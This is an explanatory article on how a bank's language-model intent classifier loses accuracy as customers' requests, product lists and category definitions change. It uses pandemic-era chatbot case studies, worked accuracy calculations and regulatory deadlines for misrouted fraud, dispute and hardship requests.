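# Keeping a bank's language-model request classifier reliable as customers' requests change

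## What a bank's request classifier does and what counts as an unfamiliar request

A request classifier is a computer model that sorts what a bank's customers write or say into a fixed list of categories called intents, such as "report a lost card" or "dispute a payment". Depending on the intent, the bank's software may open a payment form, look up a balance, show a help article or pass the customer to a member of staff. Modern classifiers use language models, which learn from large amounts of text and cope fairly well with misspellings, slang and phrasings that the bank didn't list in advance.

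A bank builds its classifier from examples it has before launch. The bank then introduces new products, changes its fees and gains customers who write differently, so the classifier receives messages its builders didn't plan for. It may misroute these messages and still report high confidence scores. People who run such a system, or judge how well a bank runs it, need to know what the model outputs and how new messages can differ from old ones.

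### From a message to an action

Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia, lets customers move money by typing to an assistant called Ryt AI. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant's design step by step and gives "tsfr 200 to bank acc" as an example message. The paper's performance figures are the builders' own, since Chua, Tan and colleagues include staff of the bank and of YTL AI Labs, which developed the assistant with the bank.

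The message first goes to a guardrail, a filter for abuse such as threats, fraud, requests for private data and attempts to extract the system's instructions. This message passes and goes to the intent classifier, whose instructions list six categories: payments, past transactions, account details, spending insights, general questions about the bank's products, and casual or off-topic chat. The classifier labels the message PAYMENT. It can also mark a message as unclear, and the customer then gets a short question back.

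The label activates the payment agent, a model with its own instructions for transfers. The agent tries to fill in the recipient's name, the bank, an account number or similar identifier, the amount, and a reference. The customer has supplied only the amount, so the agent asks for the rest. Software then checks the fields against banking rules, and the bank's back end checks the balance, the transfer limits and the money-laundering rules. Finally, the customer sees a summary and must approve, decline or edit it. Malaysian rules require a second proof of identity for a transfer to another person when the amount or the day's total exceeds RM250. A transfer of RM200 therefore needs only one confirmation, unless the customer has already sent more than RM50 that day.

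The guardrail, the classifier and the agents all run on one language model with under 10 billion parameters, and each adds a small set of weights trained for its own job. The developers trained the classifier's weights on about 100,000 anonymised examples full of typos, informal phrasing and mixed languages, which is why it can handle "tsfr".

Those examples date from before most of the bank's current users joined. Chua and colleagues reported more than 50,000 users. By April 2026, according to The Rakyat Post's *1.2 Million Users In Just Over Seven Months* (2026), the bank had passed 1.2 million, and nearly half of them had used Ryt AI. The bank also announced that it would introduce a pay-later card and in-app investing in the following weeks. None of the six published categories obviously fits an instruction such as "put 500 in the growth fund". It isn't a transfer to a recipient, and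 the chat category covers messages unrelated to banking. Ryt Bank may well have added categories since, but someone would have had to notice the gap first.

Other banks' lists of intents are longer. Banking77, a public collection of bank customers' questions, has 77 intents. *Navigating the Unknown* (Sali and Toraman, 2025) uses data from a real banking application with 88 intents and about ten training examples for each, far fewer than Ryt Bank's 100,000.

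The calculations here use an invented bank whose classifier has 50 intents and receives 100,000 requests a week. At launch, 2% of requests, or 2,000 a week, are out of scope, meaning that they match none of the 50 intents. Then the bank launches a new product, customers start asking about it, and the out-of-scope share rises to 6%, or 6,000 a week.

### Three ways to build the classifier

An encoder classifier starts from a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which turns the text into a list of numbers. A final layer, trained on the bank's labelled examples, converts that list into one score per intent. These models are small and quick. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026) describes a classifier for financial questions that has roughly 60 million parameters and sorts a query in tens of microseconds on a dedicated chip. If the classifier's confidence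 exceeds 0.85, the system passes the query on with the predicted label. Below that threshold, the system asks the customer to rephrase, or rewrites the query automatically and tries again.

The bank can also do without a trained final layer and compare each new message with stored examples. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a text, arranged so that similar texts lie close together. *KumbhDoot* (2026), the design of a public-service assistant for mass gatherings, stores about 520 example questions in English, Hindi and Marathi under 26 intents. For a new message $q$ with embedding $\phi(q)$, and stored examples with embeddings $e_i$ and intents $y_i$, the system computes

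$$i^* = \arg\max_i \, \langle \phi(q), e_i \rangle, \qquad \hat{y} = y_{i^*}$$

The angle brackets stand for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, which measures their similarity. The system gives the message the intent of its most similar example and keeps the similarity as a confidence score. The bank can add a new intent by supplying a few examples of it.

A prompted model is a general-purpose large language model that receives the list of intents in its instructions and writes out the name of one. It needs no training examples from the bank. The prompt in *TRACER* (2026) lists the 77 intents of Banking77 and tells the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to put each query into exactly one of them. The model returns text, with no score unless the prompt asks for one, and the label is not always on the list. On CLINC150, a public test with 150 intents from ten domains,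 the same model occasionally produced labels it had not been given, such as "pause_music". Ryt Bank's classifier combines the types. It is a generative model with a list of categories in its instructions, but it has also had extra training.

Whether a trained classifier, a prompted language model or a nearest-example classifier works best depends on how many labelled examples the bank has. Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared all three in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*. On ATIS, a set of airline enquiries with 4,978 training sentences, a trained RoBERTa got 95.9% right and a prompted Claude Haiku got 84.1%. On CLINC150, they got 89.1% and 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference, and a nearest-example classifier got 75.1%.

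That last figure does not fit well with the results in *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026). Across eight classification tasks, including Banking77, their best embedding model averaged 90.8% and their best prompted model 85.2%. Rodrigues and Vas used a small embedding model that is several years old, which probably explains much of the difference; a recent model with 212 million parameters averaged 89.6% in the comparison by El Assadi and colleagues. El Assadi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison was also uneven, because the embedding classifiers used all the labelled examples while the prompted models received little more than the category names.

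The models differ far more in speed and price than in accuracy. Rodrigues and Vas measured a median of 2.4 milliseconds per request for RoBERTa and 981 for the prompted model. The prompted model's list price was $0.25 per thousand requests, or about $25 a week for the invented bank. That is hardly a reason to choose one design over another, but a one-second wait in a spoken conversation might be.

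### Why the classifier always names an intent

An encoder classifier turns its scores into percentages with a formula called the softmax. If the final layer gives intent $i$ the score $z_i$, and there are $C$ intents, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 100%. The $C$ known intents take up the full 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these".

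Suppose a customer of the invented bank asks "Can I buy gold through the app?", and the bank has no intent for investments. The final layer gives "open a savings account" a score of 6 and each of the other 49 intents a score of 0. Since $e^6$ is about 403 and $e^0$ is 1, the softmax gives the savings account 403/(403 + 49), or 89%. This is above the 0.85 threshold, so the system sends the customer to the wrong form. If all 50 scores were equal, each intent would get 2%, and a system without a threshold would still pick one of them.

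The percentage also depends only on the differences between the scores. If we subtract 5 from all fifty, so that the savings account has 1 and the rest have −5, the percentage is still 89%. A message that fits every intent badly, but one of them slightly less badly, can therefore get as high a percentage as a textbook request. *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the closed-world assumption, under which developers train the model as if the messages in use will come from the same distribution as the training examples.

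Rodrigues and Vas demonstrated this limit by splitting the intents of CLINC150 into two lists of 75. A RoBERTa model trained on list A scored 96.8% on requests from list A and 0% on requests from list B. It could not have scored higher on list B because it has no output for an intent outside its list. The prompted model, which was given the relevant list in each test, scored about 94% on both.

As a remedy, developers add a fifty-first intent, "something else", and train the classifier on examples of it. This helps to a degree, but Shen and colleagues point out that "something else" has no boundaries. Any set of examples covers only a small part of what people might say, and a classifier trained on it may fail to recognize the rest.

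The other two designs also pick from a list, but they differ in how strictly they must choose an intent. A nearest-example classifier always returns an intent, because some stored example is always the nearest. However, its similarity scores do not have to add up to 100%, so a message far from every example keeps a low score. A prompted model can be given an extra option for messages that fit none of the real intents, as Sali and Toraman did with one named "fallback". Whether the model uses this option when it should has to be tested.

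At the invented bank, a classifier that cannot label a request as out of scope gets every out-of-scope request wrong, however well it handles the rest. Its accuracy can therefore be at most 98% at launch and 94% after the new product. The errors may also be concentrated in one intent. In-scope requests average about 1,900 a week per intent, so if the 4,000 additional out-of-scope messages all resemble one existing intent, they will outnumber an average intent's genuine requests by about two to one.

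### How the stream of requests can shift

Write $x$ for a message and $y$ for the intent that a well-informed member of staff would give it. $P(x,y)$ is then the probability that a request picked at random has the wording $x$ and the right answer $y$. Distribution shift means that this probability differs between training and use:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$$

To sort the ways in which this can happen, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, split the joint probability in two equivalent ways:

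$$P(x,y) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

$P(y)$ is the mix of intents, and $P(x \mid y)$ is how customers with a given intent word their requests. $P(x)$ is the mix of wordings across all intents, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the correct intent for a given wording.

**The mix of intents changes.** Suppose card payments fail across the country one morning, and "card payment declined" grows from 3% of requests to 20%. The share of each intent, $P(y)$, has changed, but the wording customers use for each intent, $P(x \mid y)$, has not. Researchers call this prior probability shift or label shift. Every message is still of a known type, but the right estimates for ambiguous messages change. For example, suppose customers with a failed card payment and customers with a failed transfer are equally likely to write "my payment didn't go through". If the two problems are normally equally common,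 the right estimate is 50% for each. If card failures outnumber failed transfers nine to one during the outage, the right estimate for a card failure becomes 90%, but the classifier's percentages still reflect the old mix.

**The wording changes.** The bank adds a microphone button to its app, and requests start to arrive as long, rambling transcripts with misheard words. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of requests, $P(x)$, changes but the correct label for any given request does not. González and colleagues give the example of Twitter doubling the permitted length of a tweet in 2017, which changed the texts but not what made an opinion favourable.

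**The right answer for the same words changes.** The invented bank used to send "I don't recognise this payment" to "dispute a payment". After a run of scams, it decides that such messages belong under the existing intent "report fraud". Customers still send the same messages, but the classifier now gets all of them wrong. This is concept shift, a change in $P(y \mid x)$ that occurs because the meaning of the categories has changed.

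Real changes do not fit these categories so neatly. González and colleagues show that if each class had wordings that no other class shared, a change in the mix of classes would meet the usual definitions of both label shift and covariate shift, so they add a condition to separate the two. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) argues that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish them. To tell which kind of shift has occurred, a bank will usually need to know what happened, such as an outage or a new button in the app, or have staff label some recent messages.

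A fourth case is a wholly new intent. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) formalised it in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*. In their setting, the mix of intents may change in any way and one class absent from training may appear, but customers with the old needs word them as before. A bank would want to know how large the new class is, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* that this cannot be determined from unlabelled messages without further assumptions.

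The argument is short. Let $\pi$ be the true share of the new class, and choose any number $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Shrink the share of every known intent by the factor $\rho$, and count the messages this frees up as part of the new class. The new class now has the share

$$\pi^* = 1 - \rho\,(1 - \pi)$$

and the stream of texts is exactly what it was. Treat the invented bank's out-of-scope requests as one new class with a true share of 6%, and take $\rho = 0.9$. The same texts are then equally consistent with a share of 15.4%, if some people with the new need happen to write just like people with the old ones. Statistical methods escape by assuming something about how the new messages differ from the old, and the estimate is only as good as the assumption. Reading messages is cruder and works better: if staff label 500 picked at random, they will usually get the share right to within about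 two percentage points.

### Out of scope is not the same as unfamiliar

Researchers often use one term, "out-of-distribution", for two properties of a message. A request is out of scope if it matches no intent on the bank's list. It is unfamiliar if it is unlike the messages in the training data, whether or not an intent fits. Suppose the invented bank trained its classifier on tidy English sentences and has no intent for bereavement:

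| | Familiar wording | Unfamiliar wording |
|---|---|---|
| **In scope** | "I've lost my card, please block it." | "wallet went in the river w everything in it" |
| **Out of scope** | "Please block my late father's card." | "How long do you boil lentils for soup?" |

The message about the river reports a lost card in unusual words. An alarm that reacts to unusual wording would flag it, and a member of staff would spend a minute on a request the software could have handled. The message about the late father is more dangerous. Nearly every word in it occurs in ordinary requests to block a card, so the same alarm would miss it and the software would automatically send the family a replacement card in the dead man's name. Requests like this one are called near out-of-scope because they concern banking but match none of the classifier's intents. The message about lentils is far out-of-scope. Near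 out-of-scope requests are generally harder to catch.

Sali and Toraman similarly distinguish semantic shift, where a query falls outside the known intents, from covariate shift, where customers express known intents in new wordings. Shen and colleagues don't separate the two, and treat an utterance as unsupported if it comes from a different distribution than the training set. That definition works in an experiment where the researchers decide which utterances count as supported. A bank that adopted it would be measuring how much a request differs from the training data and hoping that this indicates whether the request is out of scope.

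Whether a message is familiar depends on the classifier's training examples, and whether it is in scope depends on the bank's list of intents. "tsfr 200 to bank acc" is familiar to Ryt Bank's classifier but would be unfamiliar to one that had only seen full sentences. The request about the late father comes into scope once the bank adds an intent for bereavement. Odd wordings of known requests call for more training examples, while requests without an intent call for a new intent or a person. Concept shift can affect messages that are both familiar and in scope. "I don't recognise this payment" is familiar and has an intent that fits, but after the bank's policy change the classifier still sends it to the wrong team.

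## How customers' requests change after launch, and how much accuracy is lost

Most changes in what customers ask a bank are too gradual for anyone to write about. In the spring of 2020, however, it took only weeks for the coronavirus pandemic to close branches and lead banks to offer borrowers new kinds of relief. Several banks publicly described how they had to adapt their virtual assistants. Their accounts show how quickly requests can shift, but include little about how many requests the assistants got wrong.

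### What changed in the spring of 2020

İşbank, Turkey's largest private bank, launched its assistant Maxi in November 2018. When the bank closed its branches, customers flooded its call centre with questions, many of them about the pandemic. According to American Banker's *Turkish bank's virtual assistant strikes chord during a crisis*, Maxi's team used the call-centre logs to sort these questions into four groups: the bank's economic relief measures, postponing loan payments, postponing credit card payments, and the bank's precautions against the virus. Training Maxi to handle them took less than a week. Conversations with Maxi rose from 1.8 million in February to 3 million in April.

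İşbank thus faced new topics and more requests at the same time, and it learned about the new topics from phone calls, not from the assistant. Phone calls were a sensible place to look, since customers often call when an assistant can't help them. American Banker, a US trade publication, relied on the bank's digital-banking manager and an executive of Clinc, which supplied the software. It gives no figure for how often Maxi understood the new questions. Before the launch, the bank had collected more than 10,000 training sentences, over 2,000 of them for money transfers, so Maxi may well have handled the hastily added topics less reliably than the old ones.

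Part of the difficulty at ANZ New Zealand was that customers didn't use the bank's official term for the new relief, "home loan repayment deferrals". They asked about a "mortgage holiday", "repayment relief" or "the pause option", and staff had to teach the bank's assistant, Jamie, that these all meant the same thing. "The pause option" mentions neither a loan nor a payment, and a classifier could easily assign "holiday" to the wrong intent because customers were also asking about travel insurance.

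The topics at ANZ kept changing too. After asking about travel insurance, customers asked about their balances in KiwiSaver, New Zealand's retirement savings scheme, and about switching funds when the stock market became volatile. Queries to Jamie on the bank's contact page peaked on 25 March with a 160% increase, and banking questions rose by more than a third over the whole lockdown. *Help in a crisis*, ANZ's own account, reports that staff first updated Jamie's scripts as questions came in, then began following government announcements and the news to predict what customers would ask next. Colleagues who dealt with merchants also helped, so Jamie was ready for questions about the higher contactless payment limit as soon as it took effect.

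Bank of America found a similar gap between its own language and its customers'. The bank told PaymentsJournal that customers didn't ask how to defer a credit card payment, which it called "bank speak". Bloomberg's *BofA's AI Robot Learns 60,000 Ways to Talk About the Coronavirus* reports that in March 2020 a team began teaching the bank's assistant, Erica, a couple of hundred words and phrases related to the virus. The list eventually grew to 60,000. Most of these must be different ways of asking about a much smaller number of topics, because Erica had only a little over 700 responses even in 2025. They therefore can't be 60,000 separate intents in the sense used here, although PaymentsJournal calls them "intents".

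Truist, a US bank, built a new bot and launched it on 1 April, a few days after staff first discussed the idea. Questions about mortgages were causing the longest backlogs at the bank's contact centre, so the bot at first handled only those. It later also covered relief on credit cards and personal loans. It was never meant to answer anything else, and a customer who asked about branch hours would eventually get a contact number.

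Truist's bot began as a menu of topics that customers could click through. The bank later added a box where they could type their own questions. Customers can type anything into a box, including requests that no menu topic covers, so the bank has to deal with out-of-scope requests from the day the box appears.

*Truist's pandemic chatbot could have staying power* (Arizent) reports 20,000 sessions with the bot, based on an interview with one of the bank's technology executives. The executive counted each session as an avoided phone call, which is probably too generous, since some customers will have called the number the bot gave them. An intent can go out of use as quickly as it appeared. Use of the bot was already falling by the summer, probably because customers knew their options by then.

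Suppliers that work with many banks could see customers' questions change across countries. Kasisto, which sells a banking assistant called Kai, first saw questions about the coronavirus in the Asia-Pacific region in late January, when people mainly wanted to know what it was. Such questions appeared in North America by 14 February and increased everywhere in mid-March. During the lockdowns, customers went from asking about branch hours and safety to asking about lower interest rates, payment deferrals and fee waivers. A bank that had added an intent for "what is coronavirus?" in February would have needed several more by April.

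American Banker's *Bank chatbots work coronavirus into the conversation*, which describes Kasisto's experience, also gives one of the few figures for the size of the change. Some of the US and Canadian clients of Finn AI, another supplier, told it that requests to defer loan payments made up 30% of their calls. If deferrals made up the same share of the invented bank's 100,000 weekly requests and its classifier had no intent for them, the classifier would misroute at least 30,000 requests a week, and its accuracy couldn't exceed 70%. The share was probably lower among messages to chatbots, because people in financial trouble may prefer to speak to someone.

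The banks and suppliers in these accounts had an interest in presenting the episode as a success. IBM, for example, which supplied the software for the British bank NatWest's assistant, reports that the bank built new pandemic-related conversations in hours. Even if it did, an assistant with an answer ready can still fail to recognise many of the ways customers ask for it. Bank of America's list grew from a couple of hundred phrases to 60,000, which suggests how many wordings an assistant can miss at first. None of the accounts gives the number of customers an assistant sent to the wrong place before staff updated it.

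None of them describes an automatic alarm either. Staff at these banks learned of the change from busy phone lines, incoming questions and the news. Changes that happen more slowly than in a pandemic don't produce such obvious signs.

### Slower changes

Banks keep adjusting their assistants in ordinary times. Bank of America (2025) says it has made more than 75,000 updates to Erica since the launch in June 2018, or nearly 30 a day. An update might be anything from one new phrase to a new feature, so the figure measures the bank's effort rather than the change in customers' requests. Bank of America (2021) also reports that the number of ways to ask Erica a question grew from about 250,000 at launch to over 1 million. Customers surely used some of those phrasings from the start, and the bank only discovered them later.

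New products lead to new requests. The complaint database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, gives a rough idea of how often new products appear. The database began with credit card complaints received from June 2012. CFPB's *Release notes* show that it later added complaints about prepaid cards, going back to July 2014, and virtual currency, going back to August 2014. In 2023, the regulator added a category for earned wage access, which lets people draw their pay before payday. Ryt Bank would see the same kind of change if it launched its planned pay-later card and in-app investing.

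Rule changes affect what people ask, as ANZ found with the contactless limit, and can also affect who gets to ask. According to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*, the CFPB now tells people not to submit certain complaints about credit reports until they have raised the matter with the credit reporting company and waited more than 45 days. People filed nearly five million complaints about credit and personal consumer reports in the year before the change. If many of them now wait or give up, the mix of complaints will change even though consumers have the same problems as before. A bank can cause a similar shift by moving a help button or making customers read an article before they can open the chat.

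New channels bring in new people. According to an executive at Clinc, the pandemic forced even groups of customers who had not used digital banking to start. Bank of America (2021) counted 7 million first-time users of Erica in 2020, and 58% of all requests since the assistant's launch came in that year. First-time users haven't yet learned which phrases work. Some also write in another language or mix several, which is why Chua and colleagues trained Ryt Bank's classifier on mixed-language messages. ANZ planned to add common words from te reo Māori to Jamie's vocabulary after the assistant's first 100 days. A bank that enters a new region without examples of how people there write will receive many requests that fit its existing intents but are worded in unfamiliar ways.

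Customers have also begun to write with the help of language models. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, examined 687,241 complaints to the CFPB. Their method estimates the share of machine-assisted text in a whole collection without judging each complaint. It gave 1.5% for complaints written before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, an estimate that must reflect false positives. The estimate had reached 15.3% by August 2023 and was 17.7% a year later.

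In the first eight months of 2024, state estimates ranged from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, though the extremes are unreliable because some states had few complaints. Liang and colleagues also caution that the levelling-off after 2023 may partly reflect better language models, whose text is harder to distinguish from human writing.

Complaints to a regulator are more formal than messages in a banking app, so the share written with a language model is probably lower in banks' chats. It also isn't clear that such messages are harder to classify. A language model corrects spelling and tends to name the problem explicitly, which might help. But it also changes the length and tone of a message, and a system that flags unusual wording could react to that. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) cites work by Sang and Bae, which found that complaints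 written with ChatGPT differed measurably in their language and were more likely to win some form of relief from the company, so people have a reason to keep using it.

### When the list of categories changes

A classifier can become less accurate when the organisation changes its list of categories, even if what customers write stays the same. The CFPB's complaint form is a well-documented example. Consumers choose a product, an issue and usually more detailed options from fixed lists, and can then describe what happened in their own words. Researchers often use the complaint database in place of banks' private data, with the descriptions as texts and the consumers' choices as labels.

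On 24 August 2023, the CFPB revised the lists. CFPB's *Consumer complaint form product and issue options* (2023) records every change, and they affect a classifier in different ways:

| Change | Example | Consequence for a classifier trained on older complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | "Fraudulent loan" became "Loan opened without my consent or knowledge" | The bank can translate the old label, but different people may choose the new one |
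| Split | "Credit card or prepaid card" became two products | The old label is too broad, and someone has to use the more detailed options to divide it |
| Moved | "Lender trying to repossess or disable the vehicle" went from "Struggling to pay your loan" to a new issue, "Repossession" | The classifier gives an issue that used to be right and is now wrong |
| Added | "Earned wage access" | The classifier has no such label, and older complaints about the service carry other labels |

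If a borrower writes that the lender is threatening to take the car, a classifier trained on complaints from 2022 would assign the complaint to "Struggling to pay your loan". That label was right until 23 August 2023 and wrong from the next day. This change in the correct label for the same complaint is called concept shift.

Consumers choose the category labels themselves, so renaming a category can change which complaints are filed under it. Under credit repair services and debt settlement, the CFPB replaced "Fraud or scam" with "Didn't provide services promised". Someone who paid a genuine but useless company might not have chosen the old label but might well choose the new one. The same database column would then mean something slightly different before and after the change.

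These differences remain in the database because each complaint keeps the labels that the consumer chose from the form in use at the time. CFPB's *Summary of product and sub-product changes* (2017) describes an earlier revision on 24 April 2017, when the regulator merged 11 forms into one and reduced the number of products from 12 to 9. A developer who uses the whole database without checking the dates would train the classifier on labels from several inconsistent lists.

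One solution is to discard the older data. *Distributional sentiment modeling and anomaly detection for consumer complaint assessment* (Gao, Yang and Zhang, 2026) starts its sample on 1 September 2023, mainly to keep the labels consistent, and still has about 2.28 million complaints up to the end of June 2026. A bank with ten examples per intent would have too little data left if it did this. It would have to translate the old labels where possible and ask staff to relabel the rest.

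A revision's effect also depends on the product. The 2023 revision only reworded one detailed option for checking and savings accounts, but it added two loan types and more than 20 detailed options for mortgages. A classifier for account problems could have kept working with almost no loss of accuracy, while one that sorted mortgage complaints in detail would have needed new labels for much of its training data. The form may change again, since the regulator asked for comments on it until 2 March 2026, according to Manatt's *CFPB Updates Complaint Portal and Seeks Public Input on Intake Process*.

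Labels that depend on a company's decisions can drift even when no one officially revises them. Wang and colleagues tried to predict which complaints about checking and savings accounts would end with a payment to the customer. Between 2018 and 2026, the share that ended with a payment fell at most of the large banks. At JPMorgan Chase, it fell from roughly 35–45% to below 15%. The share also fell within the largest category of complaint, so a change in the mix of categories can't explain all of the decline. Either the complaints within each category became weaker or the banks became less willing to pay. If the banks became less willing, a model trained on the early years would predict too many payments, even for complaints with the same wording.

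### How much accuracy falls over time

No bank appears to have published a series showing how its own request classifier's accuracy changed in the months after launch. Bank of America says that more than 98% of Erica's users find the information they need, but this single figure counts users rather than requests, so someone who asks five questions and gets one wrong answer could still count as a success. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) includes an example that follows a simulated banking chatbot with five intents from week to week, but the example tracks the mix of intents rather than accuracy.

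The best available measurements therefore come from text other than bank customers' requests. One study used posts about stocks, and another used questions on internet forums. In both, the classifier chose between only two labels.

In *Predict the Future from the Past*, Guo, Hu and Yang (2023) collected 418,893 posts from 2014 to 2016 on StockTwits, a social network for investors. The posts' writers had labelled them bullish (expecting a price to rise) or bearish (expecting it to fall). For each of the 36 months except the last, the researchers trained classifiers on data up to that point, then tested them on unused posts from the same month and on posts from the next month. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the posts with a given label and is usually right when it assigns that label.

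The researchers also compared three ways of using past data. These are the results for BERT, averaged over the 35 pairs of months:

| Training method | F1, same month | F1, next month | Loss | F1 for bearish posts, next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model trained on all months so far | 67.4 | 66.2 | 1.2 | 43.0 |
| New model trained on the latest month only | 72.5 | 67.8 | 4.7 | 45.2 |
| Previous month's model, updated with the latest month | 79.1 | 75.8 | 3.3 | 59.5 |

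Every trained model did worse on the next month's posts. Guo and colleagues call the first method the most robust because its score fell the least. But a bank that chose it for that reason would have picked the method with the lowest score of the three on the new posts, which is the score customers would notice.

The loss was also uneven, which the averages don't show. The updated model's score fell by about 1 point on bullish posts, which were the large majority, and by 5.7 points on bearish posts. Similarly, if most of a bank's messages are about balances and transfers and few report fraud, its classifier could become noticeably worse at recognising fraud while its overall accuracy hardly changed.

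The models seem to have lost accuracy partly because they learned accidental associations. When the researchers trained a simple word-based classifier, its 30 most influential words included "bulls" and "bears", but also the company names "caterpillar" and "kellogg". A company's name predicts the mood of a post only as long as investors' opinion of the company stays the same. In the invented bank's training data, most messages that mention a trip might come from customers who want to use their card abroad. A classifier that relied on this would do badly when flights were cancelled and people started asking about insurance.

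GPT-3.5, prompted with two examples, showed no loss, scoring 66.4 on the same month and 67.5 on the next. This makes sense because it had learned almost nothing specific to the month, although it may also have seen text from the test period during its original training. It scored well below the updated BERT model, but GPT-3.5 is now old, so the gap is weak evidence about current models. A new product or a change of policy would still affect a prompted model, because its instructions contain the bank's old list of intents.

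The study only looked one month ahead. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) followed a classifier for a year and found a much larger decline. The classifier, a BERT model, predicted whether a question on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, would attract many views. For training, they labelled the 40% of questions with the most views as positive and the 40% with the fewest as negative, and left out the middle. They trained the model on questions from 23 April to 22 July 2024, then scored it weekly for 52 weeks. The questions came from five forums, with nearly 80% from the programming forum Stack Overflow.

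They measured performance with the ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen popular question higher than a randomly chosen unpopular one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The classifier they trained only once began at about 0.76 and ended below 0.45. That is slightly worse than chance, so the questions it scored higher tended to get fewer views. Some of the popular questions from May 2025 were about AI programming tools that didn't exist when the training period ended.

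The researchers also retrained a second copy every 13 weeks on all the data collected so far. Its score mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70, with peaks of about 0.80 in the weeks of retraining. The peaks may overstate its performance if the new training data included questions from the week used to score it. Even if the peaks are accurate, much of the benefit of each retraining disappeared before the next one. By the end of the year, though, the score was at least 0.2 higher than without retraining, which is enough to determine whether the classifier is useful.

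A bank's classifier probably won't decline this fast, because whether a question is popular depends on what everyone else is interested in that month, while "I've lost my card" means the same thing every year. The forum study probably overstates the danger for the parts of a bank's list that rarely change. But banks also have to deal with new categories and with requests that no intent covers. In both studies, the two labels always covered every text, so no new category could appear and the errors that come from uncovered requests couldn't be measured.

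The invented bank can combine both kinds of loss in one calculation. If $u$ is the share of out-of-scope requests and $a$ is the accuracy on the rest, a classifier that always chooses one of its 50 intents has an overall accuracy of

$$A = (1-u)\,a$$

If $a$ is 92% at launch and 2% of requests are out of scope, the overall accuracy is 0.98 × 0.92, or 90.2%, which means 9,840 errors a week. When the new product raises the out-of-scope share to 6%, accuracy falls to 86.5% and errors rise to 13,520. If customers' wording also changes and $a$ falls to 89%, a drop chosen to roughly match the updated BERT model's one-month loss, overall accuracy falls to 83.7% and errors rise to 16,340, about two-thirds more than at launch. If the bank kept testing the classifier on messages collected before launch, it would still measure 92%.

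## Which errors matter most, and what regulators require

Some of the invented bank's 16,340 weekly errors are more serious than others. A customer who asks about branch hours and gets an article on card fees will probably ask again, but one who writes "someone is emptying my account" and gets an account balance may lose more money every hour. A bank that tracks only overall accuracy counts these two errors equally.

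### Ranking errors by their consequences

The damage from a misread request depends on how fast the harm grows and whether the bank can undo it. It also depends on the law, because some messages start a deadline for the bank, and the deadline can run even if no employee has read the message. This is one reasonable ranking, from most to least serious, with a rule from at least one country for each kind of request:

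| Request | Misread as | Duty at stake |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone has my card and is spending my money" | Balance question | US, Regulation E, 12 CFR 1005.6: the customer's liability depends on how soon they report the loss |
| "I never made this payment, I want it back" | Question about past transactions | US, Regulation E, 12 CFR 1005.11: the bank must investigate, usually within 10 business days |
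| "I've lost my job and can't pay the loan" | Question about payment dates | Australia, National Credit Code, section 72: the lender must answer, usually within 21 days |
| "You froze my account and I missed my rent" | Question about account details | UK, Financial Conduct Authority rules, DISP 1.6: the bank has up to eight weeks to send a final response |
| "What time do you close?" | Question about card fees | No special deadline |

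Errors on fraud reports matter most because stolen money is often impossible to recover. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, limits a customer's liability to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss. After that, the limit can rise to $500, and a customer who leaves unauthorised transfers on a statement unreported for more than 60 days can lose more. Customers have given notice once they have taken reasonable steps to tell the bank, whether or not a particular employee receives the information. A fraud report that the classifier mislabels as a balance question could well count as notice, and the bank would then have to bear most of the later losses.

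Under Regulation E, customers can dispute a payment orally or in writing. The bank usually has 10 business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. Credit cards come under Regulation Z (12 CFR 1026.13), which requires written notice at the address the lender has given for disputes, within 60 days of the statement. A customer who disputes a credit card charge in the chat and gets an answer may think that is enough and miss the 60-day deadline.

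A borrower in Australia can give a hardship notice orally or in writing. The lender must respond by a deadline, which is later if it asks for further information. The UK's consumer credit rules (CONC 7.3) set no such deadline, but they require lenders to show forbearance to customers in payment difficulties. Hardship notices rank above most complaints because a borrower who gets no answer may miss payments, incur fees and eventually face legal action.

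UK rules define a complaint as any expression of dissatisfaction, spoken or written, justified or not, that alleges financial loss, distress or inconvenience. The customer doesn't have to use the word "complaint", so a classifier can't rely on it. A missed complaint is easier to put right than a missed fraud report, because the bank has weeks to respond (less time for most complaints about payments) and dissatisfied customers often write again.

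One message can also trigger several duties. A customer who writes "You took the payment twice and now I can't cover my mortgage" is disputing a payment, complaining about the bank and reporting financial difficulty. A classifier that assigns exactly one intent can be scored as correct on this message and still miss two of the three.

The harm a mix-up does depends on which intent is mistaken for which. If the bank mistakes a fraud report for a balance question, the customer may lose their savings, while the reverse mistake takes a few minutes of an employee's time. With 50 intents there are 50 × 49, or 2,450, possible mix-ups. The bank can't estimate a cost for each, but it can put the intents into a few groups and estimate the cost of mistaking one group for another.

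### What the US regulator found about chatbots

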